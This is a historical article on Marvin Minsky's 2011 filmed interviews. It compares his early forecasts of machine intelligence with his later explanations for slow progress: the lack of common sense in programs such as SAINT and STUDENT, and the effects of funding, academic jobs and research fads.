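# Marvin Minsky's 2011 Web of Stories interviews on early AI optimism and why progress slowed

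## The recordings and the forecasts Minsky had made before them

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI). According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky*, he studied physics at Harvard, took a doctorate at Princeton in 1954 and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1969. From the late 1950s he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he and John McCarthy, a friend from graduate school, set up one of the first AI groups. He died in Boston on 24 January 2016, according to MIT Media Lab's *Marvin Minsky, father of artificial intelligence, dies at 88* (2016).

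In the 1960s Minsky expected machines to rival human intelligence within a few decades. They had not done so by January 2011, when he recorded his life story at 83, and he spent part of the recording explaining why. His earlier forecasts help in judging those explanations, though he denied making the one people quote most often.

### The interviews as evidence

Web of Stories, a website that publishes filmed life stories, recorded Minsky on 29–31 January 2011. The site credits Christopher Sykes, a London television producer and director, as the listener. It divided the film into 151 numbered clips, each with its own title, page and transcript, and put them online between 9 and 13 May 2011. The clips are short. Clip 55, on the novelist Olaf Stapledon, lasts 29 seconds, and clip 77, on analogy, lasts just over five minutes. The transcripts include little of Sykes, whose only interjection in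 clip 20 is "Fabulous", but they keep Minsky's hesitations and false starts.

Unscripted talk like this is good evidence of what Minsky believed in 2011 but weaker evidence of what happened in 1960, as Minsky acknowledged. In *How things got done at the AI lab*, Minsky (2011) admits to an "illusion" that things there happened spontaneously, when other people were filling in the forms. In *Hiring technicians to run the AI lab properly*, he says he usually gets the credit for the laboratory's successes but mostly doesn't know how they came about.

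Older records show small errors in Minsky's recollections. In *Setting up the AI lab with John McCarthy* he recalls asking Jerry Wiesner for support and thinks, but isn't sure, that Wiesner had just become president of MIT. Wiesner took that office in 1971, long after the work began. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Minsky put the start of the project around 1958, while the biographical note on the Web of Stories pages gives 1970 as the year he founded the laboratory. Both dates are probably right. The IEEE Computer Society lists him as director of an AI group inside a larger MIT project from 1968 and of a separate AI Laboratory from 1970, so the later date seems to mark a change of status. The gist of his stories usually holds up when checked, but the dates and numbers need a second source.

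### Dartmouth, 1956

The field got its name from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Living Internet's *Dartmouth Artificial Intelligence (AI) Conference* reproduces the opening of the proposal, dated 31 August 1955, for a two-month study by ten men. Its premise was that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The group wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. McCarthy hoped to have a model of such a machine well advanced by the summer of 1956, according to Hertog (2026) in Dartmouth's alumni magazine.

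In *The beginning of the artificial intelligence community*, Minsky remembers first meeting Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who already had working programs, at the Dartmouth workshop. He values the meeting because it "created a community that hadn't existed before". He mentions no timetable. He also says that McCarthy "got funding from somewhere", although by Hertog's account Minsky was one of the four men who asked the Rockefeller Foundation for the money.

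### Forecasts in print, 1961 and 1967

Minsky's survey of the young field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in January 1961. In it he imagined a visitor to Earth who had heard about giant mechanical brains and went looking for them. The visitor found a few machines proving undistinguished theorems, playing games and telling hand-printed letters apart. Minsky thought this was enough to put the world on the threshold of an era "strongly influenced, and quite possibly dominated, by intelligent problem-solving machines". In the next sentence he declined to guess about the future, and he gave no date in the passage.

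Minsky also recognized how difficult the problem was. He explained that a program that tries every possibility can in principle solve any well-defined problem but rarely does in practice. Chess involves some 10<sup>120</sup> move choices, too many for a computer built from every particle in the galaxy, so faster hardware alone would not be enough. He doubted that any single simple mechanism would yield a general problem-solver and expected an intelligent machine to need many different mechanisms.

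Minsky came closer to a forecast, though a hedged one, in a remark he made elsewhere the same year. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, quotes him as "very optimistic" about the eventual outcome and as saying, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence."

Six years later, Minsky had dropped the hedge. On the second page of *Computation*, his 1967 textbook on the theory of computing, he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He added that by then AI would be a problem "substantially solved". This is his firmest dated forecast in his own published words. In the book's preface, Minsky (1967) was more guarded. He warned that methods were developing too fast for anyone to extrapolate from results so far,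 though he saw "no reason to suppose machines have any limitations not shared by man". That last claim is about what is eventually possible, so he could hold it whatever the timetable.

### The quotation in *Life*

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine ran a feature on Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In the article, *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". He said it would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Other researchers Darrach consulted thought this a little wishful and suggested 15 years instead.

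Muehlhauser collects evidence that Minsky disowned the quotation. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the words attributed to him. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, reports that Minsky vehemently denied them when he saw them in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". The denial at the time is stronger evidence than the one in 1997, because in 1970 the eight years had not yet passed and he had no failed prediction to disown.

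Darrach's reporting is poor in other ways too. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described the robot rolling down a corridor and searching room after room, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, told McCorduck that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

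However, Minsky liked to provoke, and Darrach may have heard a joke, or a speculation stated without its conditions. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science journalist John Horgan recalls that before a 1993 interview, a former associate of Minsky's advised him to ask whether Minsky meant an outrageous remark, and not to use it unless he said it three times. In 1997 Minsky said that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy's quip that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years", but the earliest endorsement of it that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981.

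MIT's own writing from the time reads nothing like a three-year forecast. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, reproduced on the site Daily Papert, went to the Pentagon agency that paid for much of the work. It described the field's most important problems as those of getting one system to use many different kinds of knowledge. Even Darrach's article describes Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert beginning a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary, who had a little lamb, did not have it for lunch.

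On balance, the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky expected, and it should not be listed among his forecasts without the denial. Writers often omit the denial, as the economist Gary Smith did in a January 2022 Mind Matters article that presented the quotation as a plain prediction.

### The mood of the period in the clips

Minsky's memories of the years before and after Dartmouth are mostly about luck and access to great scientists. In *A golden opportunity for young scientists after World War II*, he describes universities full of scientists who had fled Europe, where the world's best expert on a question was often down the hall. When Princeton's mathematicians wondered whether his thesis on neural networks counted as mathematics, they sent it to John von Neumann, who replied that if it wasn't mathematics yet, it soon would be. In *Having access to so many great scientists*, Minsky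 calls the period a "golden age".

In *What I think is wrong with modern research*, Minsky recalls that Bell Labs, where he and McCarthy spent the summer of 1952, told them to work on problems that might take 40 years. For someone trained that way, it was normal to work on a goal three or four decades away.

Minsky speaks calmly about the 1960s. In *Developing ideas of intelligence in the 1960s*, he remembers the 1961 paper as a set of research areas that talented students took up one by one, and says the work kept developing until the mid-1980s. He describes no moment when hopes fell, but other accounts do. Danny Hillis, who arrived at the MIT laboratory as a freshman in 1974, told McCorduck that he found AI in "explosive growth", but that by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be nothing more. Muehlhauser, having read several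 histories of the field, concludes that most AI researchers had begun to see the difficulty by the early to mid-1970s. In *The fathers of Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky criticizes his rivals for early overconfidence. He says Newell and Simon had the better programs at first, then declared too soon that they had a solid theory of human thought.

The film director Stanley Kubrick came to see Minsky about computer graphics while preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then invited him to the studios. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalls Kubrick asking whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky predicted that their voices would be very good, "but I doubt that they'll understand what they're saying very well". In 2011, he judged that this prediction had come true.

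Minsky probably had little influence on HAL, the film's thinking machine. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he says that Kubrick would not tell him the plot and that he knew little about HAL beyond its being intelligent. He did influence the props. In *I created part of "2001*, Minsky (2011) says that he sketched the mechanical hands of the film's space module, probably on the back of an envelope, during a visit of about three days. In *What was Stanley Kubrick like?*, Minsky (2011) describes Kubrick as entranced by a Super Ball, a toy that had "just come out". The Super Ball went on sale in 1965, so Minsky's advice on the film falls between his two forecasts of the 1960s.

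### The forecasts in calendar years

On 3 November 2010, three months before the Web of Stories recording, the television producer Michael Bicks interviewed Minsky for NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. Bicks suggested that the Dartmouth group had expected true AI in about 10 or 15 years. Minsky replied that it was "maybe 30 or 40 years, within a human lifetime". He still thought it could have happened, and blamed the loss of laboratories and long-term money. Asked when true AI would now arrive, he named no year and said that everything depended on the economy.

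Converted into dates, the statements look like this. A generation here means 25 to 30 years, and a lifetime means Minsky's own.

| Statement | Horizon | Calendar years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth group, 1956 | 30 or 40 years | 1986–1996 | Minsky's memory in 2010 |
| Remark of 1961 | "within our lifetime" | about 1997 if he lived to 70; he died in 2016 | Quoted by Muehlhauser |
| *Computation*, 1967 | "within a generation" | 1992–1997 | Minsky's own book |
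| *Life*, 1970 | three to eight years | 1973–1978 | Darrach's report, which Minsky denied |

The forecasts in the first three rows are compatible and centre on the 1990s. The forecast in the *Life* quotation falls eight years before the earliest year in those rows. If Minsky said it in earnest, he had cut his 1967 estimate by more than a decade in three years, which is one more reason to doubt the quotation.

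The agreement also supports his 2010 memory, at least of his own views. The memory may not hold for everyone included in the "we" of his answer, because Bicks's shorter figure had some basis. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

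Minsky was less optimistic than those two but more optimistic than most of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser cites, 27% expected adult human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer.

Minsky's advice to Kubrick does not fit his 1967 forecast. If AI was going to be substantially solved by about 1997, machines should have understood their own sentences in 2001. He may have counted language among the few abilities machines would still lack, though in 1967 he listed programs that handled "ordinary-language expressions" among the promising beginnings. He may have grown more confident in the two years or so between the visit and the book. Or, 45 years later, he may have remembered a doubt that proved right more readily than his mistaken hopes. The book is the better guide to what he expected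 at the time, because it was in print 30 years before anyone could check its forecast, whereas he recalled the Kubrick forecast after the outcome was known.

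## Why programs could do calculus before they had common sense

Minsky remembered telling Kubrick that machines would speak well without understanding much. He gave a similar explanation in 2011 for why AI had fallen short of his forecasts. He argued that the field began with subjects people find hard and advanced quickly because those subjects are easy for a machine. It then got stuck on things every small child knows. The machines lacked common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of objects and people and the ability to reason with it.

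In *AI programs 'devolving' from calculus to geometry*, Minsky recalls that programs mastered college calculus first, then high-school algebra, then the elementary geometry that pupils learn even earlier. For five or ten years, he says, "evolution seemed to be going backwards". He thinks this happened because the subjects people call easy require more knowledge of the world. People live among shapes, so much of geometry is familiar before the first lesson. A program has no such experience, so someone has to supply that knowledge. In *Unexpected problems with language machines*, he adds that highly technical things are usually much simpler than what an ordinary person deals with in everyday life.

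Researchers now usually call this contrast Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement had been evolving for far longer than abstract thought. Minsky emphasized how many different things common sense requires one to know.

### Slagle's integration program

James Slagle, a doctoral student of Minsky's, wrote the calculus program, which he called SAINT, for Symbolic Automatic Integrator (Slagle, 1961, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*). Integrating means recovering a formula from its rate of change. The reverse operation, differentiation, follows fixed rules, but a student who integrates usually has to pick a method and see whether it works.

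SAINT also searched a tree of possibilities. It compared the problem with a list of standard integrals. If none matched, it rewrote the problem, for instance by substituting a new variable, and each rewritten version became a branch to explore. Much of the skill lies in choosing the branch. For example, substituting u for x<sup>2</sup> turns the integral of 2x cos(x<sup>2</sup>) into the integral of cos u, which is sin u, so the answer is sin(x<sup>2</sup>). A student who starts by splitting the expression into 2x and cos(x<sup>2</sup>) and integrating by parts runs into the integral of cos(x<sup>2</sup>), which has no elementary formula.

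In the journal version of the work, Slagle reports testing SAINT on 54 problems from MIT's freshman calculus finals. It ran on an IBM 7090, a large computer of the day, and solved 52 of them in an average of two minutes each. He judged its performance to be about that of a good college freshman, and concluded that a commercial computer already did such work far faster and more cheaply than a person.

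SAINT needed no facts from outside mathematics. By Minsky's account, it was also only ten pages long. Slagle wrote it in Lisp, a compact programming language that McCarthy had invented. Joel Moses, the student who took up the problem next, told Minsky that he needed a couple of months to understand those pages. Even if they were unusually dense, ten pages is very short for a program that covered a large part of a college course.

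### Bobrow's algebra program

Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT turned algebra story problems, written in a restricted form of English, into simultaneous equations. Bobrow (1964) described it in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, another thesis that Minsky supervised.

STUDENT first replaced some phrases with standard ones, so that "twice" became "2 times". It then marked the words for arithmetic operations, such as "plus" and "per", broke the text into simple sentences and rewrote each sentence as an equation. The words left between the operators became the names of the unknowns. In one of Bobrow's problems, Tom runs 45 advertisements, and the number of customers he gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of that number. STUDENT treated "number of customers Tom gets" as a single label, much as a pupil would write x, and calculated 2 × (0.2 × 45)<sup>2</sup> = 162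 without any information about what a customer is.

Minsky's own illustration, in *Developing programs that could understand written questions*, is a drive between New York and Boston. He puts the distance at 230 miles "or whatever" and the car's fuel economy at 15 miles per gallon, and asks how much fuel the trip will use. Bobrow's thesis contains almost the same problem with 250 miles, and his printed run shows how STUDENT would have handled Minsky's version:

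| Source of the equation | Equation |
|---|---|
| The car gets 15 miles per gallon | gas consumption = (15 × miles) ÷ (1 × gallons) |
| The distance is 230 miles | distance between Boston and New York = 230 × miles |
| How many gallons will it take? | unknown = number of gallons used on the trip |
| A relation already in the program's store | distance = gas consumption × number of gallons used |

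The first three lines were not enough because they don't connect distance with fuel. STUDENT reported this and searched its store of general facts, where it found the fourth line and the rule that distance equals speed times time. It then assumed that the "distance" in the stored relation was the distance between Boston and New York, and matched the other names in the same way. The answer is then 230 ÷ 15, or about 15.3 gallons. With Bobrow's 250 miles, it is about 16.7 gallons.

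Minsky leaves out the fourth line. In his telling, STUDENT could solve the problem because it "knew" that "per" makes a fraction, although it did not know what a car or gasoline was. But it also needed a fact about driving, which Bobrow had put into its store as an English sentence. The same store held the facts that a foot is 12 inches and that Mary is a person. This strengthens Minsky's argument, because even a schoolbook problem required something that any driver knows but that a person had to enter by hand.

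Minsky rated STUDENT at ninth- or tenth-grade level, comparable to "typical not very good students" on that kind of problem. Bobrow acknowledged that users had to keep calling the same thing by nearly the same name. He also noted that STUDENT could not solve the old puzzle of how long two spigots take to fill a tub together when one alone takes one hour and the other takes two. The equation solver could not handle an unknown that cancels out of the calculation, as the size of the tub does here.

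Bobrow also thought that, on a computer with more memory, the program's techniques would handle most story problems in first-year algebra books. The exceptions were wordy problems and those that relied on unstated information about the world too complicated to fit in a single sentence. He thought it would be quite easy to add the differentiation needed for some calculus problems. In 1964, everyday knowledge already looked like a bigger obstacle to him than college mathematics.

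### How well the chronology holds up

Minsky describes a progression from calculus back to algebra and then to geometry, but only the step from calculus to algebra happened in that order. In *'You can pull something with a string, but not push it'*, he dates the first attempts at proving theorems in Euclidean geometry to around 1958, three years before SAINT (calculus) and six before STUDENT (algebra). He also hesitates over the decade in the calculus clip, where he says "the early 1960s" and then changes it to the 1970s.

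Even that step compares two different kinds of task, because SAINT was given formulas and STUDENT was given English sentences. STUDENT's difficulty was translating the English into equations, after which the algebra was mostly routine. A calculus problem stated in words would have posed the same difficulty. Geometry is the weakest of Minsky's examples for a similar reason. A proof from Euclid's axioms is as formal as an integral, and a program can search for one without the experience of handling shapes that people may learn from.

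The explanation still holds because it does not depend on the order of events. It requires only that the essentials of some subjects fit into a short program while those of others do not. The two theses show this difference, since SAINT did well with a small stock of methods, while STUDENT stopped wherever a problem depended on knowledge that nobody had typed in.

Minsky had published this explanation before the 2011 interviews. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, a 1982 essay, he urged researchers to find out how machines could use ordinary common sense before asking about works of genius. In *Common Sense* (2005), a draft chapter for his book *The Emotion Machine*, he wrote that many things everyone does are more complex than the expert skills that attract more respect. He blamed programs' lack of common sense on the way people wrote them. A programmer usually supplies only the knowledge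 that seems necessary for one problem, while every normal child picks up millions of fragments of knowledge and skill.

### The string, the umbrella and the fable

Minsky made three specific claims in 2011 about what machines still could not do. In the best known, from *Why can't machines do things that babies can?*, he says that no machine understands "in any deep sense" why you can pull something with a string but not push it. He explains that once a string is straight it cannot get longer, so the object has to follow or the string breaks. If you push, the string curls up, and it takes no force to push a loop. He says every normal child understands this, but no program he knows of does.

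Minsky's second claim was that no system understood enough about the real world to know when people would take an umbrella. People usually dislike getting wet, so they will probably take one when they go out in the rain. They will not take one swimming, because then they want to get wet or do not mind. The example is a good one because a program whose only rule was that people avoid water would get the swimmer wrong. It would also have to consider what the person is trying to do.

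Minsky's third and broadest claim, in *Will machines ever understand Aesop's fables?* (2011), is that no program could read a simple story and say something about its moral, or about what kind of person would be pleased or annoyed to hear it. He says computers could book flights and solve physics problems, but none knew much about people or practical objects.

One group at MIT had begun working on stories by then. Winston (2014), in *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System*, describes a program that read stories of 20 to 100 simple sentences, and dates its first work on recognizing themes to a student's 2010 thesis. Given a summary of *Macbeth*, Genesis took 43 facts from the text and inferred another 38 using 39 rules. It then searched the result for patterns and found revenge, because Macbeth harms Macduff and this leads Macduff to harm Macbeth. It also found a Pyrrhic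 victory in Macbeth's brief success.

By 2014 Genesis could also do something close to Minsky's test of who would be pleased. Given an account of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, it classified them as misguided revenge when reading as a friend of Estonia, and as teaching Estonia a lesson when reading as a friend of Russia. This makes Minsky's "no programs" a slight exaggeration, at least for the years just after the recording. But Genesis depended on its researchers for the rules and patterns, and Winston broadly agreed with Minsky, writing in 2014 that no language system had the common sense to understand what it was reading.

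### Analogy and logic

Minsky also thought that researchers had the wrong model of reasoning. In *Analogy is the difference between human and computer thinking*, he says he does not believe people use "anything very much like logic". He thinks they notice that a new situation resembles an old one in some ways but not others, and ask which resemblances matter for the problem. Then they redescribe the situation to bring out the features that might help. He guesses that a person does something like this every few seconds. For example, someone crossing a room sorts its contents, mostly without noticing, into obstacles, harmless things and things too fragile or expensive to knock over. He complains that almost nobody was working on programs that made productive analogies.

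The 2005 draft describes how this might work, using the example of Charles giving Joan a book. The book moves from one hand to another, Joan gains permission to use it, and Charles may be hoping for her favour. Minsky proposed that the mind links these physical and social interpretations, so that a person who finds one unhelpful can switch to another without starting again. He called such a linked set a "panalogy", short for parallel analogy.

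Minsky probably overstates how rarely people use logic, and he offers no experiment in the clip to support the claim. People can follow a proof, and his own account of the string is a small deduction from the fact that a taut string cannot stretch. His claim about analogy has better support, some of it from his own students' work. Slagle's first conclusion from SAINT was that pattern recognition is fundamentally important. Even in calculus, where each step is strictly logical, the program had to recognize the type of problem before it could choose a good step.

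### Right answers and deep understanding

Minsky's three examples are no longer hard questions for programs to answer. Current language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can explain why a string can pull but not push, when a person wants an umbrella, and what the moral of a well-known fable is.

But these answers are weak evidence of reasoning because they are all in print. Minsky stated the string fact in his 2005 draft, where he also explained that people go indoors in the rain because they dislike getting wet. Editions of Aesop often print the moral under the story. A new fable is a better test, especially with Minsky's question about who would be annoyed by it, which the printed morals don't cover. One could also ask about a wet string that has frozen stiff overnight. A frozen string can push things, so a model that has only stored the usual statement about string will get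 the answer wrong.

Language models also reversed the order of progress that Minsky described. Early ones could explain why people carry umbrellas but still made mistakes in arithmetic, and AI began proving major open theorems only later. This order fits Minsky's explanation better than the one he described did. If common sense mainly consists of knowing many ordinary things, a system trained on what people write about ordinary life should acquire it early. The new order fits Moravec's explanation less well, at least for common sense that people can put into words.

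Whether the models understand strings "in any deep sense" depends on how one defines understanding. Under Bobrow's working definition, a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions based on the information in them. Current models easily meet this definition, and STUDENT met it within its narrow range without knowing what a car was. Minsky said in 1968 that STUDENT showed "the power of using meaning to solve linguistic problems", a remark that opens O'Reilly's textbook chapter *STUDENT*. In 2011 he marvelled that the program did so well when "it didn't know what most of the words meant". The two remarks are compatible, because STUDENT used the meanings of a few arithmetical words and ignored the rest, but by 2011 Minsky had come to care more about the words it ignored.

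People who credit today's models with understanding can appeal to Minsky's 1982 essay. He wrote that most people suspect an illusion when computers do what would take thought in a person. He thought they were wrong, and that they knew too little about their own minds to say what machines lacked. A story in *An early understanding of basic physics* also supports crediting models with understanding. At a circus in Boston, Minsky watched a clown balance a spinning plate on a stick that grew to 70 or 80 feet, and realized the audience didn't know that a longer stick is easier to balance. He was right, because a long stick topples more slowly. He says everyone knows about string, yet people miss equally elementary facts. If human common sense is this patchy, gaps in a model's knowledge do not by themselves show that it understands nothing.

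The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program which only manipulates symbols understands nothing, however good its answers. Test scores can't settle that objection, because it would apply even to a perfect score. Other sceptics argue more narrowly that a model may be repeating patterns from its training text, and tests on new material can settle this case by case.

The 2005 draft suggests what such tests should look for. Minsky wrote that few fragments of knowledge are useful unless they are connected to reasons or goals. Someone who understands string knows that it tangles when loose, that it breaks when pulled too tight, and that one should fill a package before tying it up. He also complained that a typical program gives up when it lacks knowledge, whereas a person finds another way to proceed. By that standard, understanding comes in degrees, and STUDENT had very little of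 it, because when its stored relations and stock phrases ran out, it could only ask the user for another fact. How a current model handles a problem that is new to it is better evidence of understanding than any answer about string.

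## Why Minsky thought research had stalled

Minsky thought machines still lacked common sense because of how society funded research and how researchers chose their problems, not because the problem was too hard. When Bicks asked him in a 2010 NOVA interview how hard it was to build an intelligent machine, he said, "I don't think it's so hard." He argued that funders had grown impatient, universities had stopped hiring, too few people studied ordinary thinking, and most of the field was following fads. Any of these claims could be false, and some hold up much better than others.

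### Impatient funders

Minsky recalls that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, once gave promising young scientists five-year and sometimes ten-year grants. He thinks that by 2011 people had to write a new proposal every year. In *The conflict between AI research and computer science*, he also says that nobody can expect a company to pay for ideas that might take 20 or 30 years to mature, because investors would see only a loss. In *The opportunities for research within Artificial Intelligence*, he remembers how easy it used to be to get funding. He asked the psychologist George Miller how to pay for a learning machine, and a few weeks later money had appeared from "some magic source".

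The claim about yearly proposals is wrong as he states it. The standard NIH grant runs for up to five years, with a progress report each year, and since 1986 the agency has had an award that can support a scientist for ten. But young researchers did have to wait longer. Scientists with PhDs won their first major NIH grant at an average age of about 36 in 1980 and about 42 by 2010. The NIH is also a poor guide to AI funding, because most of the early American money for AI came from the Pentagon.

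The Pentagon's record supports Minsky more strongly. Its research agency, ARPA, funded the MIT laboratory in the 1960s with few conditions. The history *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* calls this period a "fortunate phase". But in 1969 Congress required military-funded research to have direct military relevance, and the agency began asking for practical applications. In 1983 it started a ten-year computing programme that spent about a billion dollars on goals such as a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. Funding for AI therefore continued after 1980, but much of it was now for specific products.

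Minsky's best example complicates his claim about companies. Bell Labs, which had told him to work on problems that would take 40 years, belonged to AT&T. Until its break-up in 1984, AT&T had a telephone monopoly, so it could be patient with research and pass the cost on to its customers without losing them to competitors.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, is a better test because it now underlies almost all leading AI systems. Researchers popularized its standard training method in 1986. In 2012, 26 years later, a deep network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Universities and public funders paid for much of the work in between, although Bell Labs supported important research on handwriting recognition. Companies then took over most of the spending, and some accepted years of losses.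 Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind did not make a profit until 2020. Minsky was roughly right about who pays during an idea's first decades, but he was wrong if he meant that investors would never tolerate years of losses on AI research.

### Too few university jobs

Minsky told NOVA that almost all his students became professors until the 1970s, but almost none did afterwards because the universities were full. He thought longer lives made this worse because few professors were retiring, and estimated that people in developed countries had gained 15 years of life since 1950.

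The early part of this is credible. Hillis says in *Marvin Minsky's intellectual generosity* that most of the people who came to head AI laboratories had been Minsky's students. Minsky was also right that university growth slowed. According to the US Department of Education, college enrolment more than doubled in the 1960s and grew by about 41 per cent in the 1970s, then by 14 per cent in the 1980s and 11 per cent in the 1990s. But computer science grew much faster than universities overall. American universities set up their first computer science departments in the 1960s, and by 2010 well over a hundred awarded doctorates in the subject.

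The argument from lifespan is weaker. American life expectancy at birth rose by about ten years between 1950 and 2010, but life expectancy at 65 rose by only about five. A change in the law probably mattered more. From 1994, universities could no longer make tenured professors retire at 70, though the shortage Minsky describes had begun well before then.

Minsky's own students are also a small and unusual sample. The first ones entered a field with almost no professors. In *The Society of Mind theory developed from teaching*, he says that he later had fewer students, which would by itself have meant fewer future professors. In *Losing students to lucrative careers*, he gives another reason: the ablest students had little choice but to join a law firm or a bank, because nobody would pay them to spend five or ten years on a long shot. He connects this with the "world depression", but the financial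 crisis of 2008 cannot explain a slowdown that he dates to about 1980.

### How many people studied common sense

In the Web of Stories clip on analogy, Minsky estimates that tens of thousands of people in the field were working on particular methods, such as simulating evolution or calculating probabilities from large amounts of data. He knew of only 20 or 30 with full-time support to make theories of ordinary human reasoning, though a few minutes later he says "10 or 20 or maybe 30".

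Nobody counted the general theorists, and any count would depend on who qualifies as one. However, Minsky's own figures cast doubt on the explanation that research stalled because there were too few of them. He told Web of Stories that in the 1960s there were three main AI groups, at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with 10 or 15 people each, and that they were "very productive". That makes 30 to 45 people, many of whom worked on particular problems. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) covers computer vision in the most detail. If groups that small could do so much, 20 or 30 general theorists in 2011 were not obviously too few.

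At least one project on common sense also had patient funding. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, which aimed to give a computer everyday knowledge by having people write it down, and a consortium of companies paid for its first decade. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat* describes Cyc as still pursuing that goal after close to 40 years. Cyc never produced a machine with a child's common sense, so time and money were not enough on their own. Minsky could have replied that Cyc relied heavily on logic, which he thought was the wrong model of human reasoning.

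Minsky also had a low opinion of crowded fields. In Electronic Design's *Marvin Minsky* (2008), he recalled that only four other researchers worked on neural networks when he started. He said the field had since grown to many thousands, with an interesting discovery only every few years, and put each researcher's chance of making a significant contribution at less than one in 1,000. That may be sound career advice, but it is little help in predicting where the next advance will come from, and the Toronto result came out of that crowded field four years later.

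### Fads, chess and Watson

Minsky most disliked the crowd's belief that one method would be enough. He told Web of Stories that large numbers of people were following "monotheistic fads". One group thought an intelligent machine would work by making predictions. Others thought it needed only a huge set of rules, perhaps 10,000 or 10 million.

The second idea was behind the rule-based systems of the 1980s, which act by finding the hand-written if-then rule that fits the situation. Minsky grants that they were good at airline reservations and sometimes at predicting the stock market, until competitors got the same program. This is a fair summary. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to choose the parts for customers' orders and saved millions of dollars a year, but the program needed thousands of rules and a staff to keep them up to date. These programs were useless outside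 the subjects their rules covered. Sales of the specialized computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in the late 1980s.

Game-playing programs impressed Minsky even less. In Web of Stories' *A short history of chess playing machines*, he explains the method that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1950. The program lists its possible moves and compares them by looking at the moves that could follow. (Minsky credits Newell and Simon with an early program that used a 6 × 6 board, but the program came from the Los Alamos laboratory.) In *Did the chess playing machines have an impact?*, Minsky doubts that any of these programs had a serious effect on the search for general intelligence. They were faster than people at simple steps, as a steam shovel is faster than a person with an ice pick, but they "couldn't solve other kinds of problems". Chess researchers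 had doubts too, and in *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, Marsland and Wilkins (1991) urged the field to pause and ask what chess had contributed to AI.

Minsky's objection fits the chess programs of his time but fits later ones less well, because in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method.

Watson, the computer IBM built to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, was a harder case for Minsky. It beat two champions in February 2011, about two weeks after the Web of Stories recording. In the NOVA interview, Bicks pointed out that Watson combined formal logic, machine learning and databases, which sounds like what Minsky had been asking for. But Minsky was unmoved, and guessed that a fast search for rhymes and about 20 other tricks might answer most of the questions. He said that matching five keywords might give the right answer 80 per cent of the time,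 with no understanding of the question.

Minsky wanted to read a scientific paper before judging Watson, and IBM's team had just published one in that autumn's *AI Magazine*. It described more than 100 techniques for proposing answers and scoring the evidence, and a final stage that had learned how much weight to give each score. Watson was therefore closer to a system that coordinates many methods than Minsky assumed. But all those methods were used for one kind of task, and IBM later struggled to adapt the technology to cancer treatment. Having many methods was only half of Minsky's proposal. He also wanted a machine that could recognize what kind of problem it had and change its approach.

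### A manager for many methods

In *'I want an anti-fad fad'*, Minsky says that every simple theory of intelligence works for some problems and fails for others. For instance, a program that imitates evolution can solve certain problems but does not have the billions of years that evolution had. He thinks people are resourceful because they have "maybe 20 or 30 different strategies" and some "higher level management" to choose among them. He wanted funders to give more researchers five or ten years to work out how to combine existing theories.

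The proposal comes from the Society of Mind, his theory that intelligence comes from many different simple processes working together. In Web of Stories' *Psychology should not be like physics*, he says that he and Papert developed it after deciding that psychologists were wrong to imitate physicists. Physicists can explain an enormous range of events with Newton's three laws or Maxwell's four. Minsky recalls that the psychologist Clark Hull looked for similar laws of behaviour and had about 120 by the time he gave up. Minsky and Papert instead asked what the hundred most useful ways of thinking were, and what decides which one to use.

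The manager has to identify the kind of problem and keep track of which methods have worked on that kind before. If those methods all fail, it can redescribe the problem so that other methods apply. For example, splitting a restaurant bill looks like division, but if one guest had only soup, a person may notice that the real problem is how to avoid annoying a friend. Knowledge of people then becomes more useful than arithmetic.

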